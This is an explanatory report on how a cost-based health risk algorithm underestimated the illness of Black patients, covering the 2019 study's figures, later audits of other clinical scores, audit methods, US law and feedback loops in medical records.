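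### Why equal spending went with unequal illness

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses, so differences in which illnesses the two groups had explain only part of it.

An example with invented prices shows how this gap makes an accurate cost prediction misleading about health. Say each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of conditions:

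White patient with 4 conditions: 4 × $2,000 = $8,000

Black patient with 4 conditions: 4 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $6,200

Black patient with 4.9 conditions: 4.9 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $8,000

A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the first and third patients the same score, although the third is sicker. It ranks the second patient well below the first, although they are equally ill. Improving the cost predictions would not correct these scores, since the predictions are already perfect.

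Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. Black patients cost slightly more than White patients with the same score, but they would have cost less if the algorithm had based its predictions on illness alone. It must therefore have used other inputs to predict which patients would spend less than expected for their illness. Past spending is the most obvious candidate, since trouble getting care tends to persist.

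Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients, but had fewer outpatient visits. We would expect this pattern if some patients were getting treatment late.

The study could not show how much each possible cause contributed. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone was insured. Poorer patients may still have trouble with transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to patients' distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

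### Where the figure of 46.5 percent comes from

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure came from a simulation that repeatedly swapped a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next two patients were equally healthy.

In an invented example of the procedure, a programme has ten places, and the algorithm has given eight to White patients and two to Black patients.

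| Patients | Number of chronic conditions |
|---|---|
| White, above the threshold | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Black, above the threshold | 8, 7 |
| White, below the threshold | 7, 6, 4 |
| Black, below the threshold | 6, 5, 4, 4 |

The Black patient with six conditions replaces the White patient with one. Next, a Black patient with five conditions replaces a White patient with two, and a Black patient with four replaces a White patient with three. The patients in the next pair both have four conditions, so the swapping stops. Black patients now have five of the ten places instead of two.

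But the simulation leaves two White patients below the threshold, with seven and six conditions, outside the programme, because it only moves Black patients in and White patients out. If the programme chose the ten people with the most conditions, Black patients would get four places. The swap measures how differently the algorithm treated the two groups, but a hospital that ranked everyone by health would probably see a smaller change.

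People often miss this distinction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that training the algorithm on illness instead of cost raised the Black share of its top group to 46.5 percent. But when the researchers trained a model on illness, that share was 26.7 percent.

The exact result of the swap may also depend on details of the simulation. In his slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan describes the same procedure but reports that the Black share rises from 17.7 to 36.1 percent. The share at least doubles in both versions.

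### Training the model on a different label

The researchers trained three new models to see how much the choice of label mattered. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained all three on the same two-thirds of the data, excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third.

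The table shows how much of each outcome fell on the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

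Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for 41 percent more of the patients' chronic conditions but 27 percent less of total spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that all three labels looked reasonable. The models trained on them made highly correlated predictions, and each model predicted the other models' outcomes fairly well. A developer comparing the models by accuracy alone would have had little warning that they would select such different patients.

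The label mattered for sex as well as race. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that a model trained on the study's data to predict cost overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while a model trained to predict health showed no such gap.

The researchers concluded that developers should worry about the label first. Their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), says that an algorithm aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. That is a fair warning against relying on removing race, but the inputs still matter. As the previous section described, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found more high-need patients with a cost model after removing some of its features.

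### How much the doctors corrected

Most enrolment decisions at this hospital involved a doctor as well as a score, so doctors could have noticed sick patients whom the algorithm had ranked too low. To find out whether they did, the researchers compared the 1.3 percent of patients in the sample who enrolled with those who would have filled the same number of places under each of four other selection rules.

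| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second row shows what would have happened if doctors had enrolled the same number of people at each score but picked them at random. The actual Black share of enrollees was 0.9 percentage points higher than in that scenario. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a small correction of the algorithm's bias, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (P = 0.83).

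The last column shows that the enrolled patients had no more chronic conditions than patients chosen at random from those with the same scores. A model trained to predict health would have found patients with nearly twice as many.

These numbers give little reason to think that clinical judgement was making up for the score's flaws. They don't prove that the doctors chose badly, because enrolment also depended on rules about where a patient lived and which practice they attended, and a doctor may have known that a very sick patient already had plenty of help.

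The comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm made things worse than they would have been without it. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before assuming that it does harm. In unpublished work on health, criminal justice and education, his team had found that algorithms were biased, but less than people were. The hospital's doctors were responding to the algorithm's scores, so their choices can't show whom they would have picked without them.

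### What the 84 percent reduction measures

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label. They kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

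(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 0.84

The 84 percent is therefore a reduction in excess illness among Black patients at a given score. It does not measure how many more Black patients would get a place in a programme, or any improvement in health. It comes from an experiment with the company's data, not from a tool in use at a hospital. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the company, hoping to include the improvements in a future version.

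The change also did not remove the bias completely. About a sixth of the excess remained, perhaps partly because the new index still contained a prediction of cost. A short summary that the journal Science printed with the article nevertheless says that dropping cost as a proxy "eliminates" the bias.

### How the company and the regulators responded

The study did not name the algorithm, but news reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States.

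Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. Optum said hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with many other kinds of information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth added that the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care that hospitals could address.

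The first part of this reply is correct and does not conflict with the study, which argues that accurate cost predictions were the problem. The second part fairly describes how a hospital should use such a tool. But at the hospital in the study, patients with high enough scores were identified automatically, and doctors who had the extra information barely changed the result.

On 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared online, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The officials wrote that the discriminatory results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They also warned that no insurer or health company could rely on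 an algorithm with a discriminatory effect, as MLex reported in *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019).

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna, to CMS, and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The senators asked the companies which algorithms they used and how they guarded against bias, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office. They asked CMS whether it required health plans and hospitals to submit data on their algorithms, and set a deadline of 31 December, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

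These letters put pressure on the industry, but they contained demands for information rather than findings. The New York officials relied on the published study and had not yet tested the algorithm themselves.

### Whether the condition counts measure illness

The researchers measured health mainly by counting diagnoses, which also depend on access to care, though less than spending does. If Black patients at this hospital were less likely than White patients to have their illnesses recorded, the true gap in health was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients, and the study underestimated the bias.

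The error could also be in the opposite direction, because Black patients had more hospital stays and emergency visits, and each was another chance to record a disease. We can't tell from the counts alone which effect was larger.

The biomarkers are useful here because a blood pressure reading doesn't depend on which codes a doctor enters. They agree with the counts for all five diseases that the researchers examined. They are still imperfect evidence, because the hospital had blood sugar results only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. If doctors had to be more worried about Black patients than about other patients before testing them, the results would make Black patients as a group look sicker than they were. Clinics measure blood pressure at most visits, so that comparison is less likely to be biased in this way.

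A bigger problem with the remedy is that a model trained to predict recorded conditions will still underestimate illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give a similar warning about labels based only on diagnoses. The 84 percent figure has the same problem, because the company also used recorded conditions to measure the remaining bias.

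The care management programme could have affected the results, because the researchers measured health in the same year that some patients were enrolled. If the programme had quickly made those patients healthier, the measurements would have understated how ill they were when the algorithm scored them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the programme on health.

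The programme may have affected spending more. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalysed the released data, found that the errors in cost as a measure of illness differed between enrolled patients and others. One explanation is that closer supervision leads to more care, and so to higher bills for the same number of conditions. But the hospital did not enrol people at random, so the enrolled patients may have differed in other ways. Only 1.3 percent of the sample was enrolled, so the programme is unlikely to explain the difference in cost between Black and White patients.

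### Whether one hospital is enough

Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, objected that the study covered a single academic medical centre. She asked in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice is to combine several kinds of information.

The manufacturer's own replication found the same bias in data on nearly 3.7 million people across the country, so the problem with the score was not limited to one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) also found that models predicting high expenses from a national survey inherited racial bias, though they did not use Optum's product.

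Other companies had also built their tools around cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. That figure covers all such tools, and nobody has shown that they are all equally biased.

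Burghard's question remains open for everything that depended on the hospital, because the thresholds, the doctors' choices and the composition of the programme all come from one site. The programme might have been fairer at a hospital that treated the score as one clue among many, and worse at one that followed it strictly. The company's replication also included only people with commercial insurance, so it provides no evidence about people on Medicaid or without insurance. In a country with a different health system, the difference in spending between equally ill groups could be larger, smaller or absent.

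### Saving money, meeting need and doing good

If a hospital runs a care management programme to save money, one could argue that the algorithm served its purpose and that the researchers criticised it for failing to meet a different goal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the people with the highest future costs might offer the most savings.

The researchers reply that total cost is a poor target even for saving money. Care management increases some kinds of spending, such as primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing the crises that send people to hospital. A patient who needs an expensive drug every month will have high costs with or without the programme, so enrolling that patient can save little.

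In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost found 21.5 percent of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total cost, and its top group included one and a half times as many Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model. At this hospital, there was little conflict between saving money on emergencies and choosing sicker patients. But not every emergency visit is preventable, so these figures show where a programme might save money but not how much it would save.

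The sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help most. A count of conditions would rank a man with advanced kidney failure ahead of a woman with only two conditions, one of them uncontrolled diabetes. But the man may already see specialists every week and gain little from another nurse, while the woman might avoid losing a foot if someone helped her get her insulin.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem at the start of their article. They write that finding the people who will benefit most requires estimating how much the programme would change each person's health. Health systems avoid that difficult task by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the researchers judged the algorithm on the same assumption. Their biomarker results make that assumption more plausible, because better care can often reduce high blood pressure and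 high blood sugar. But they did not measure how much the patients in their simulations would have gained from a place in the programme.

A hospital could measure how much the program helps by giving places at random to some eligible patients and comparing their health with that of the others. Black patients make up a larger share of those selected when the algorithm predicts health instead of cost. That increase shows that places would go to sicker people, but not how much the program would help them.

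Coots and colleagues argue that an algorithm should be judged by its effects on people's lives. They criticise researchers who try to equalise the rates at which different groups are selected, because groups may differ in risk and equal rates can then harm everyone. They still accept the main finding about this algorithm. Black patients were sicker than others with the same score, and the algorithm was directing help towards healthier people.

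## Later audits and how to test for cost-as-proxy bias

Since 2019, researchers have audited several other health algorithms, but few predict cost. Most predict either use of care, such as a return to hospital, or an event such as death. The audits found errors in both directions, and some found little difference between groups.

### A cost score in Medicaid

Many Medicaid programmes use the Chronic Illness and Disability Payment System (CDPS), which predicts a person's costs from personal characteristics, diagnoses and medicines. Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients*, tested it on 2.6 million people in six states. CDPS predicted too little spending for Black patients and too much for White patients, with errors of $11 to $46 per person per month.

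CDPS got spending itself wrong, whereas the fault in the 2019 audit was that patients with equal spending were not equally ill. If Black patients on Medicaid also cost less than equally ill White patients, the two errors add up, but the study had no separate measure of illness to check whether they do.

Patel and colleagues also trained a new model on data from 10 million people in 26 states and Washington, DC. It was trained to predict whether a person would go to an emergency department without an emergency, or enter hospital for something that good outpatient care might have prevented. The model flagged 9.7 percent of the Black patients who later had such a visit or stay, compared with 8.9 percent of White, 6.5 percent of Hispanic and 6.3 percent of other patients. The standard cost-based approach had flagged a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients, so the new model reversed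 that gap, but gaps with other groups remained.

The new label may not account for all of the improvement, because the model also had new features, such as trends in a person's visits and local air quality, and a more flexible fitting method. When the researchers used these to predict cost, the errors for Black and White patients also shrank, to between $5 and $25 a month. The new label also still depends on visits.

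### Readmission models in Maryland and Florida

In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. Two were LACE and HOSPITAL, scores that hospital staff use to choose patients for extra help after discharge. The researchers left two blood results out of HOSPITAL because the data lacked them. They tested the third, the model behind CMS's readmission measure, with its original weights and again after retraining it on local data.

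The table shows the error rates in Florida.

| Model | Readmitted patients it missed: White | Black | Other patients it flagged: White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL (modified) | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS, original weights | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| CMS, retrained | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

Every model missed a larger share of the White patients who came back and wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not. Patients from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods showed the same pattern as Black patients when compared with everyone else, though the gaps were smaller. At face value, this suggests that the models are biased against White and richer patients.

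But error rates can differ between two groups even when a score means the same thing for both. Suppose a score is either low or high, and in both groups 10 percent of patients with a low score and 40 percent of patients with a high score return to hospital.

| | Healthier group | Sicker group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low score | 900 | 700 |
| Patients with a high score | 100 | 300 |
| Low-score patients who return | 90 | 70 |
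| High-score patients who return | 40 | 120 |
| Share of returning patients the score misses | 69% | 37% |
| Share of other patients it flags | 7% | 22% |

The sicker group has fewer missed cases and more false alarms because more of its members have high scores. In both states, Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients and returned to hospital more often, so some of the difference in the real data probably arose this way.

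Wang and colleagues suggest another reason. Some of the "false alarms" may be people who became ill again but did not go back to hospital, because they could not or because they put it off. If so, a hospital that reduced false alarms by giving Black patients less help would take that help from people who already have trouble getting care. Researchers cannot test this with the discharge records, because nobody examined the patients who stayed at home.

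The gaps between Black and White patients were smaller in hospitals with more Black patients, but smaller gaps do not necessarily mean better outcomes. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70 percent of patients were Black, patients of both races returned more often than average.

### Emergency admissions in Scotland

Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admission for about 80 percent of the population, and family doctors use it to plan care for people at high risk. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) compared the score's performance by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, urban or rural residence, and mainland or island residence. The score was well calibrated across these groups, but its rates of missed cases and false alarms differed between them, as in the example above.

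This is useful evidence from a country where care is free to patients. It also covers distance, which audits in the United States often leave out. But the calibration result is about admissions, so it can't show whether islanders put off going to hospital because they have to take a ferry.

### Scores for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health system with more than 9 million people enrolled. Its Care Assessment Need (CAN) score predicts hospital admission and death, and primary care teams use it to find patients at risk.

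CAN seems to somewhat underestimate Black veterans' risk of dying. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* that age influences the prediction of death within a year more than any other input, and that Black veterans die younger than White veterans. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* reports that the difference in scores disappeared once researchers matched Black and White veterans on age. Reweighting the data and fitting separate models by race had not closed the gap in missed cases. Predicting death instead of cost therefore removes one source of bias but can leave others.

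Another VA tool, STORM, estimates the risk of overdose and suicide-related events among patients prescribed opioids. Since 2018, a team must review the cases of patients at very high risk. List and colleagues report that in a VA test on 4.2 million patients, the model's errors differed by race and ethnicity. However, the test data lacked some of the inputs that the tool uses in practice, and some groups, such as American Indian veterans, were too small for firm conclusions.

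A later study compared veterans with similar STORM scores over the following six months. *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, published by The Incidental Economist, reports that Black veterans were less likely than White veterans to have a recorded serious adverse event, and that Black, Hispanic and Asian veterans were less likely to die. Gaps in the records could explain the difference in adverse events but are unlikely to explain the difference in deaths. STORM probably overestimated the risk for these groups, unless the case reviews had helped them more than they helped White veterans. Whether the overestimate harmed them depends on whether a review brings extra support or makes it harder to get pain medicine.

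Some other overdose scores, such as NarxCare, count how many prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used. A patient who has no regular doctor and sees whoever is available could get a higher score for that reason alone. The STORM results can't show how large this effect is.

### Missed appointments

Clinics also predict which patients will miss an appointment. More than 142 health care organisations use a model from Epic, a large supplier of health record software. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 patients of a public health system in Fort Worth, Texas, where 43 percent of patients paid for themselves or relied on charity care.

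The model predicted poorly for everyone. It had a 0.58 chance of ranking a patient who missed an appointment above one who did not, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its ratio of predicted to actual missed appointments was 0.99 overall, but 0.86 for Black patients, 1.01 for Hispanic patients, 1.05 for White patients and 1.27 for the remaining patients. The overall ratio was close to 1 because underprediction for Black patients offset overprediction for the other groups.

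The effect of such an error depends on what the clinic does with the score. If it calls patients who seem likely to miss their appointment, underestimating that risk for Black patients means some of them won't get a call. Other clinics use the predictions to double-book slots, expecting one of the two patients not to come. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains how this practice can produce racial disparities, since patients with a lower predicted chance of attending end up sharing slots. At these clinics, underestimating a patient's risk of missing an appointment would protect that patient from being double-booked.

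An audit of a children's model was more encouraging. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* reports that the model, which used 46 features, had a 0.90 chance of ranking two patients correctly and worked well across racial and ethnic groups, including small ones. The chance was only 0.64 when using just a child's past rate of missed appointments, which many clinics rely on.

### How much of the evidence is independent

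These audits cover millions of people, but most compared a score with the outcome it already predicts.

| Score | What it predicts | What the audit compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| CDPS | Cost | Cost |
| LACE, HOSPITAL and CMS | Readmission | Readmission |
| SPARRA | Emergency admission | Emergency admission |
| CAN | Hospital admission and death | Death |
| STORM | Overdose and suicide-related events | Recorded adverse events and death |
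| Appointment models | Missed appointments | Missed appointments |

Only one of these audits tested a cost score, and it did not compare levels of illness among people with the same score. The direct evidence that predicted cost understates illness therefore still comes mainly from the hospital in the 2019 study and the manufacturer's replication, with some support from the national survey that Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy analysed. This evidence is strong for that manufacturer's product but weaker for others.

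There is less new evidence than the number of papers suggests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues learned something new about features, but they used data that Obermeyer's team had released. Many other papers only describe Obermeyer's findings again. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) uses them as an example of staff not understanding a tool. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to show how a proxy can misrepresent its target. Neither paper adds new data about cost scores.

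Disability is a conspicuous gap in these audits. Patel's team tested cost models for disabled people on Medicaid but compared the errors only by race and ethnicity. Disabled people may have high costs for equipment and personal care while still struggling to get ordinary treatment, so a cost score could overestimate or underestimate how ill they are.

### An audit step by step

Obermeyer and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* in 2021 to help organisations audit their own algorithms. It tells them to list every algorithm they use and put someone in charge of the list, then screen each algorithm for bias, retrain or suspend any that fail, and set up routines to prevent new problems. Screening begins by comparing what the organisation wants to know (the ideal target) with what the algorithm predicts (the actual target).

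Suppose a health system wants to give four of eight patients a place in a care management programme. Half of the eight live near a clinic and half live far from one.

1. **Name the ideal target.** The programme is for people with illnesses that extra care could help, so the target is need. "High-risk patients" would be too vague, because it doesn't say what they are at risk of.

2. **Name the actual label.** The vendor's documents should give the outcome, the period and the people it was measured on. Here the label is spending in the following year.

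3. **Find a measure of need that does not depend on use.** The health system sends a nurse to examine all eight patients at home, including those who never see a doctor. The nurse counts the chronic conditions that are present, whether or not anyone had recorded them.

| Patient | Distance to clinic | Predicted spending | Actual spending | Conditions on record | Conditions found at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
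| Ann | Near | $9,000 | $8,500 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | Near | $9,000 | $9,500 | 3 | 3 |
| Cora | Far | $9,000 | $8,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | Far | $9,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 6 |
| Ella | Near | $3,000 | $2,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | Near | $3,000 | $3,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Gita | Far | $3,000 | $2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Hugh | Far | $3,000 | $4,000 | 2 | 5 |

4. **Compare need across groups at equal scores.** The cost predictions look perfect. Patients with a $9,000 prediction cost $9,000 on average in both groups, and patients with a $3,000 prediction cost $3,000. But among patients with the higher score, those who live far away have an average of five conditions and those who live nearby have three. At the lower score, the averages are three and one. Using only the conditions on record, the auditor would have found a gap of half a condition at each score instead of two.

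5. **Retrain on another label and compare who gets a place.** The cost model selects Ann, Ben, Cora and Dev, who have 16 conditions between them. A model that perfectly predicted recorded conditions would select the same four people. A model that perfectly predicted the nurse's findings would choose Dev, Hugh, Cora and either Ann or Ben, who have 18. Hugh gets a place only if the label includes illness that nobody had recorded.

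Eight patients are far too few for a real audit, since one unusual person can change an average. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2, an auditor needs about 250 people from each group at a given score to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of half a condition. The groups also need to be specific, because an average for all Asian patients, for example, can hide a poor result for one community.

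The third step is the hardest, because most health systems have no independent measure of need. They could examine a random sample of patients, but people who have trouble reaching a clinic will also have trouble getting to an examination, so staff may have to travel to them. They could also survey people about their symptoms and diagnoses, though Denise could not report nerve damage she doesn't know about. Death registers cover almost everyone, but they don't record pain or disability, and they reveal the error too late to help the people who died.

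An organisation that has only laboratory results from ordinary care can still repeat the comparison that Obermeyer's team made. It should report how many people in each group had a result, because patients who weren't tested may be sicker or healthier than those who were.

### The readmission checklist

A checklist can reveal some problems before anyone has data for an audit. Wang and colleagues published one in 2022 with 11 questions about a model's design, data, validation and use. The questions include whether the label is a suitable proxy for need, whether some groups have more missing data, and whether staff might respond to the same score differently for different patients.

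When the researchers tried the checklist on four readmission models, they found a mismatch in the Johns Hopkins ACG system. Its developers trained the model on claims, but many hospitals run it on health records. A health record shows that a doctor prescribed a drug, while a claim shows that the patient collected it. Black patients in the United States collect a smaller share of their prescriptions, so the model may treat them as taking medicines they never received.

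The checklist also covers what happens after the score appears. Hospitals usually treat a LACE score above 10 as high risk, but the evidence for that threshold is mixed. In one readmission programme, the score and the actual choice of patients agreed only 65 percent of the time.

A checklist can't measure how large a problem is. The researchers rated LACE and HOSPITAL as having the most possible sources of bias and HATRIX the fewest. Yet in the 2024 audit, which the same researcher led, the modified HOSPITAL score had some of the smallest gaps between Black and White patients. This doesn't show that HOSPITAL is unbiased, because the audit compared the scores with actual readmissions, which are a poor measure of need according to the checklist.

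### Comparing labels on a small sample

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before training a full model. It uses an autoencoder, a model trained to compress each patient's data into a few numbers and reconstruct the original data from them. The autoencoder needs more examples to do this well for a group whose patients vary more. Among the patients a label marks as high-risk, AEquity estimates how many examples the autoencoder needs for each group. A large difference between two groups suggests that the label is selecting different kinds of patients from each.

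The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the data released after the 2019 audit, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. When total cost defined high risk, the two groups' values differed by 0.47. AEquity uses a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other (2^0.47 ≈ 1.4). The difference was also significant when avoidable cost defined high risk. The test found no significant difference with chronic conditions (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16), which made them the preferred label under this method.

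This finding agrees with the 2019 result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use the same data. The method's advantage is speed, since a developer could compare several labels using about a thousand records. Among low-risk patients, the groups still differed with every label, though the difference was smallest when the label was chronic conditions.

AEquity can miss bias that affects the records themselves. If no clinic has examined Denise's feet, her data resemble those of a healthier woman, and the method may show no difference between two groups when one is sicker. It can also falsely indicate bias when two groups differ for a harmless reason, such as age. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify poor access as the cause of a difference unless the data include information about access. The method compares only the labels it is given, and a better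 label may require expensive new measurements.

### What insurers disclose and what the law requires

Insurers still predict cost. Patel and colleagues described CDPS in 2024 as the most common model in Medicaid, and Medicare still uses the HCC score to set payments. It is harder to find out how many care management programmes still choose patients by such a score.

Companies have said little about this bias. After the 2019 audit, eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment to Scientific American. In 2021 a federal health research agency asked the public which algorithms were in use and whether they were biased, and emailed the request to about 170,000 people and organisations. Jain, Brooks and colleagues analysed the 42 responses in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023). Only one came from a payer, so the responses can't show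 what other insurers do. That payer said it used algorithms "in almost every aspect of our business", including care management, financial forecasting and marketing.

The main federal duty to look for bias comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A May 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". From 1 May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

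The duty to search for tools depends on a tool's inputs, but the bias in the 2019 audit came from the label. That algorithm left out race but would still have qualified because it used age and sex. A cost model with none of the listed inputs would fall only under the general ban on discrimination. The department also said that the rule on decision tools does not cover software for scheduling patients, so many uses of the appointment models fall outside it. The rule does not prescribe a particular test, so a hospital could review a cost score without comparing how ill people with the same score are.

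## How predictions shape the records that later models learn from

An audit checks a score against existing records. Once a hospital acts on the score, some patients get care they would not otherwise have had, and the next year's records include that care. Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts.

The new records can affect later predictions in two ways. First, many health systems recalculate scores every month or year from patients' latest records, so extra visits can raise a person's score even if the model stays the same. Second, developers retrain models on recent data, which changes the weights applied to everyone, including people whose care the old score never affected.

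*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in health care, although they had appeared in predictive policing, where software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. Researchers have since measured parts of several loops in real patients and simulated complete ones.

| Loop | What goes in | What changes | What returns as data |
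|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Past spending | Places that spent more get larger budgets | More spending in those places |
| Testing | Known risk factors, such as family history | People with those risk factors get more tests | More diagnoses among them |
| Coding | The list of diagnoses that raise payment | Insurers and hospitals search for those diagnoses | More of those codes, often for milder illness |
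| Extra care | Past use of care | People with high scores get a nurse and more appointments | More visits and diagnoses, or fewer hospital stays |

### How an unequal start can persist or grow

Suppose two groups of equal size have equal need, but the first has better access to care and accounts for 60 percent of recorded use. Each year a health system divides a fixed amount of care between them according to last year's records. If s is the first group's share, its share next year depends on the rule:

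In proportion to recorded use: s

By the square of recorded use: s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Four-fifths by recorded use, one-fifth by need: 0.8 × s + 0.2 × 0.5

| First group's share of care | In proportion | By the square | One-fifth by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one year | 60% | 69.2% | 58% |
| After two years | 60% | 83.5% | 56.4% |
| After three years | 60% | 96.2% | 55.1% |

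Under the first rule, the gap never closes. A model that predicted 60 percent for the first group would be right every year, so an audit comparing predicted with actual use would show no error.

If each round squares the ratio of care between two groups, a group that starts with 1.5 times as much care as the other then has 2.25 times, 5 times and nearly 26 times as much. Squaring represents the effect of any system that ranks people and favours those at the top. For example, a programme that accepts only the highest scores gives a group with a small lead far more than a proportional share of the places.

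Under the third rule, the first group's lead over an equal share shrinks by a fifth each year. If a fifth of the care follows need but the rest follows the square, the first group's share keeps rising until it settles near 89 percent. Squaring doubles a small lead when the split is close to equal, so more than half of the care has to follow need before the gap closes.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar model of policing by Ensign and others. If officers go where the police have discovered the most crime, even a slight difference in crime between two areas eventually sends all the officers to one area. In the health example, need is the same and only the records differ.

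Real health systems are less extreme, because people who go without care may become so ill that they go to an emergency department. They then get some care because they are ill, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Budgets that follow past spending

The first rule describes a regional authority that sets two towns' health budgets by predicted spending. The town with the larger budget can open more clinics, its residents use them, and their spending confirms the prediction. The other town has no clinics, so its residents spend less and appear to need less care.

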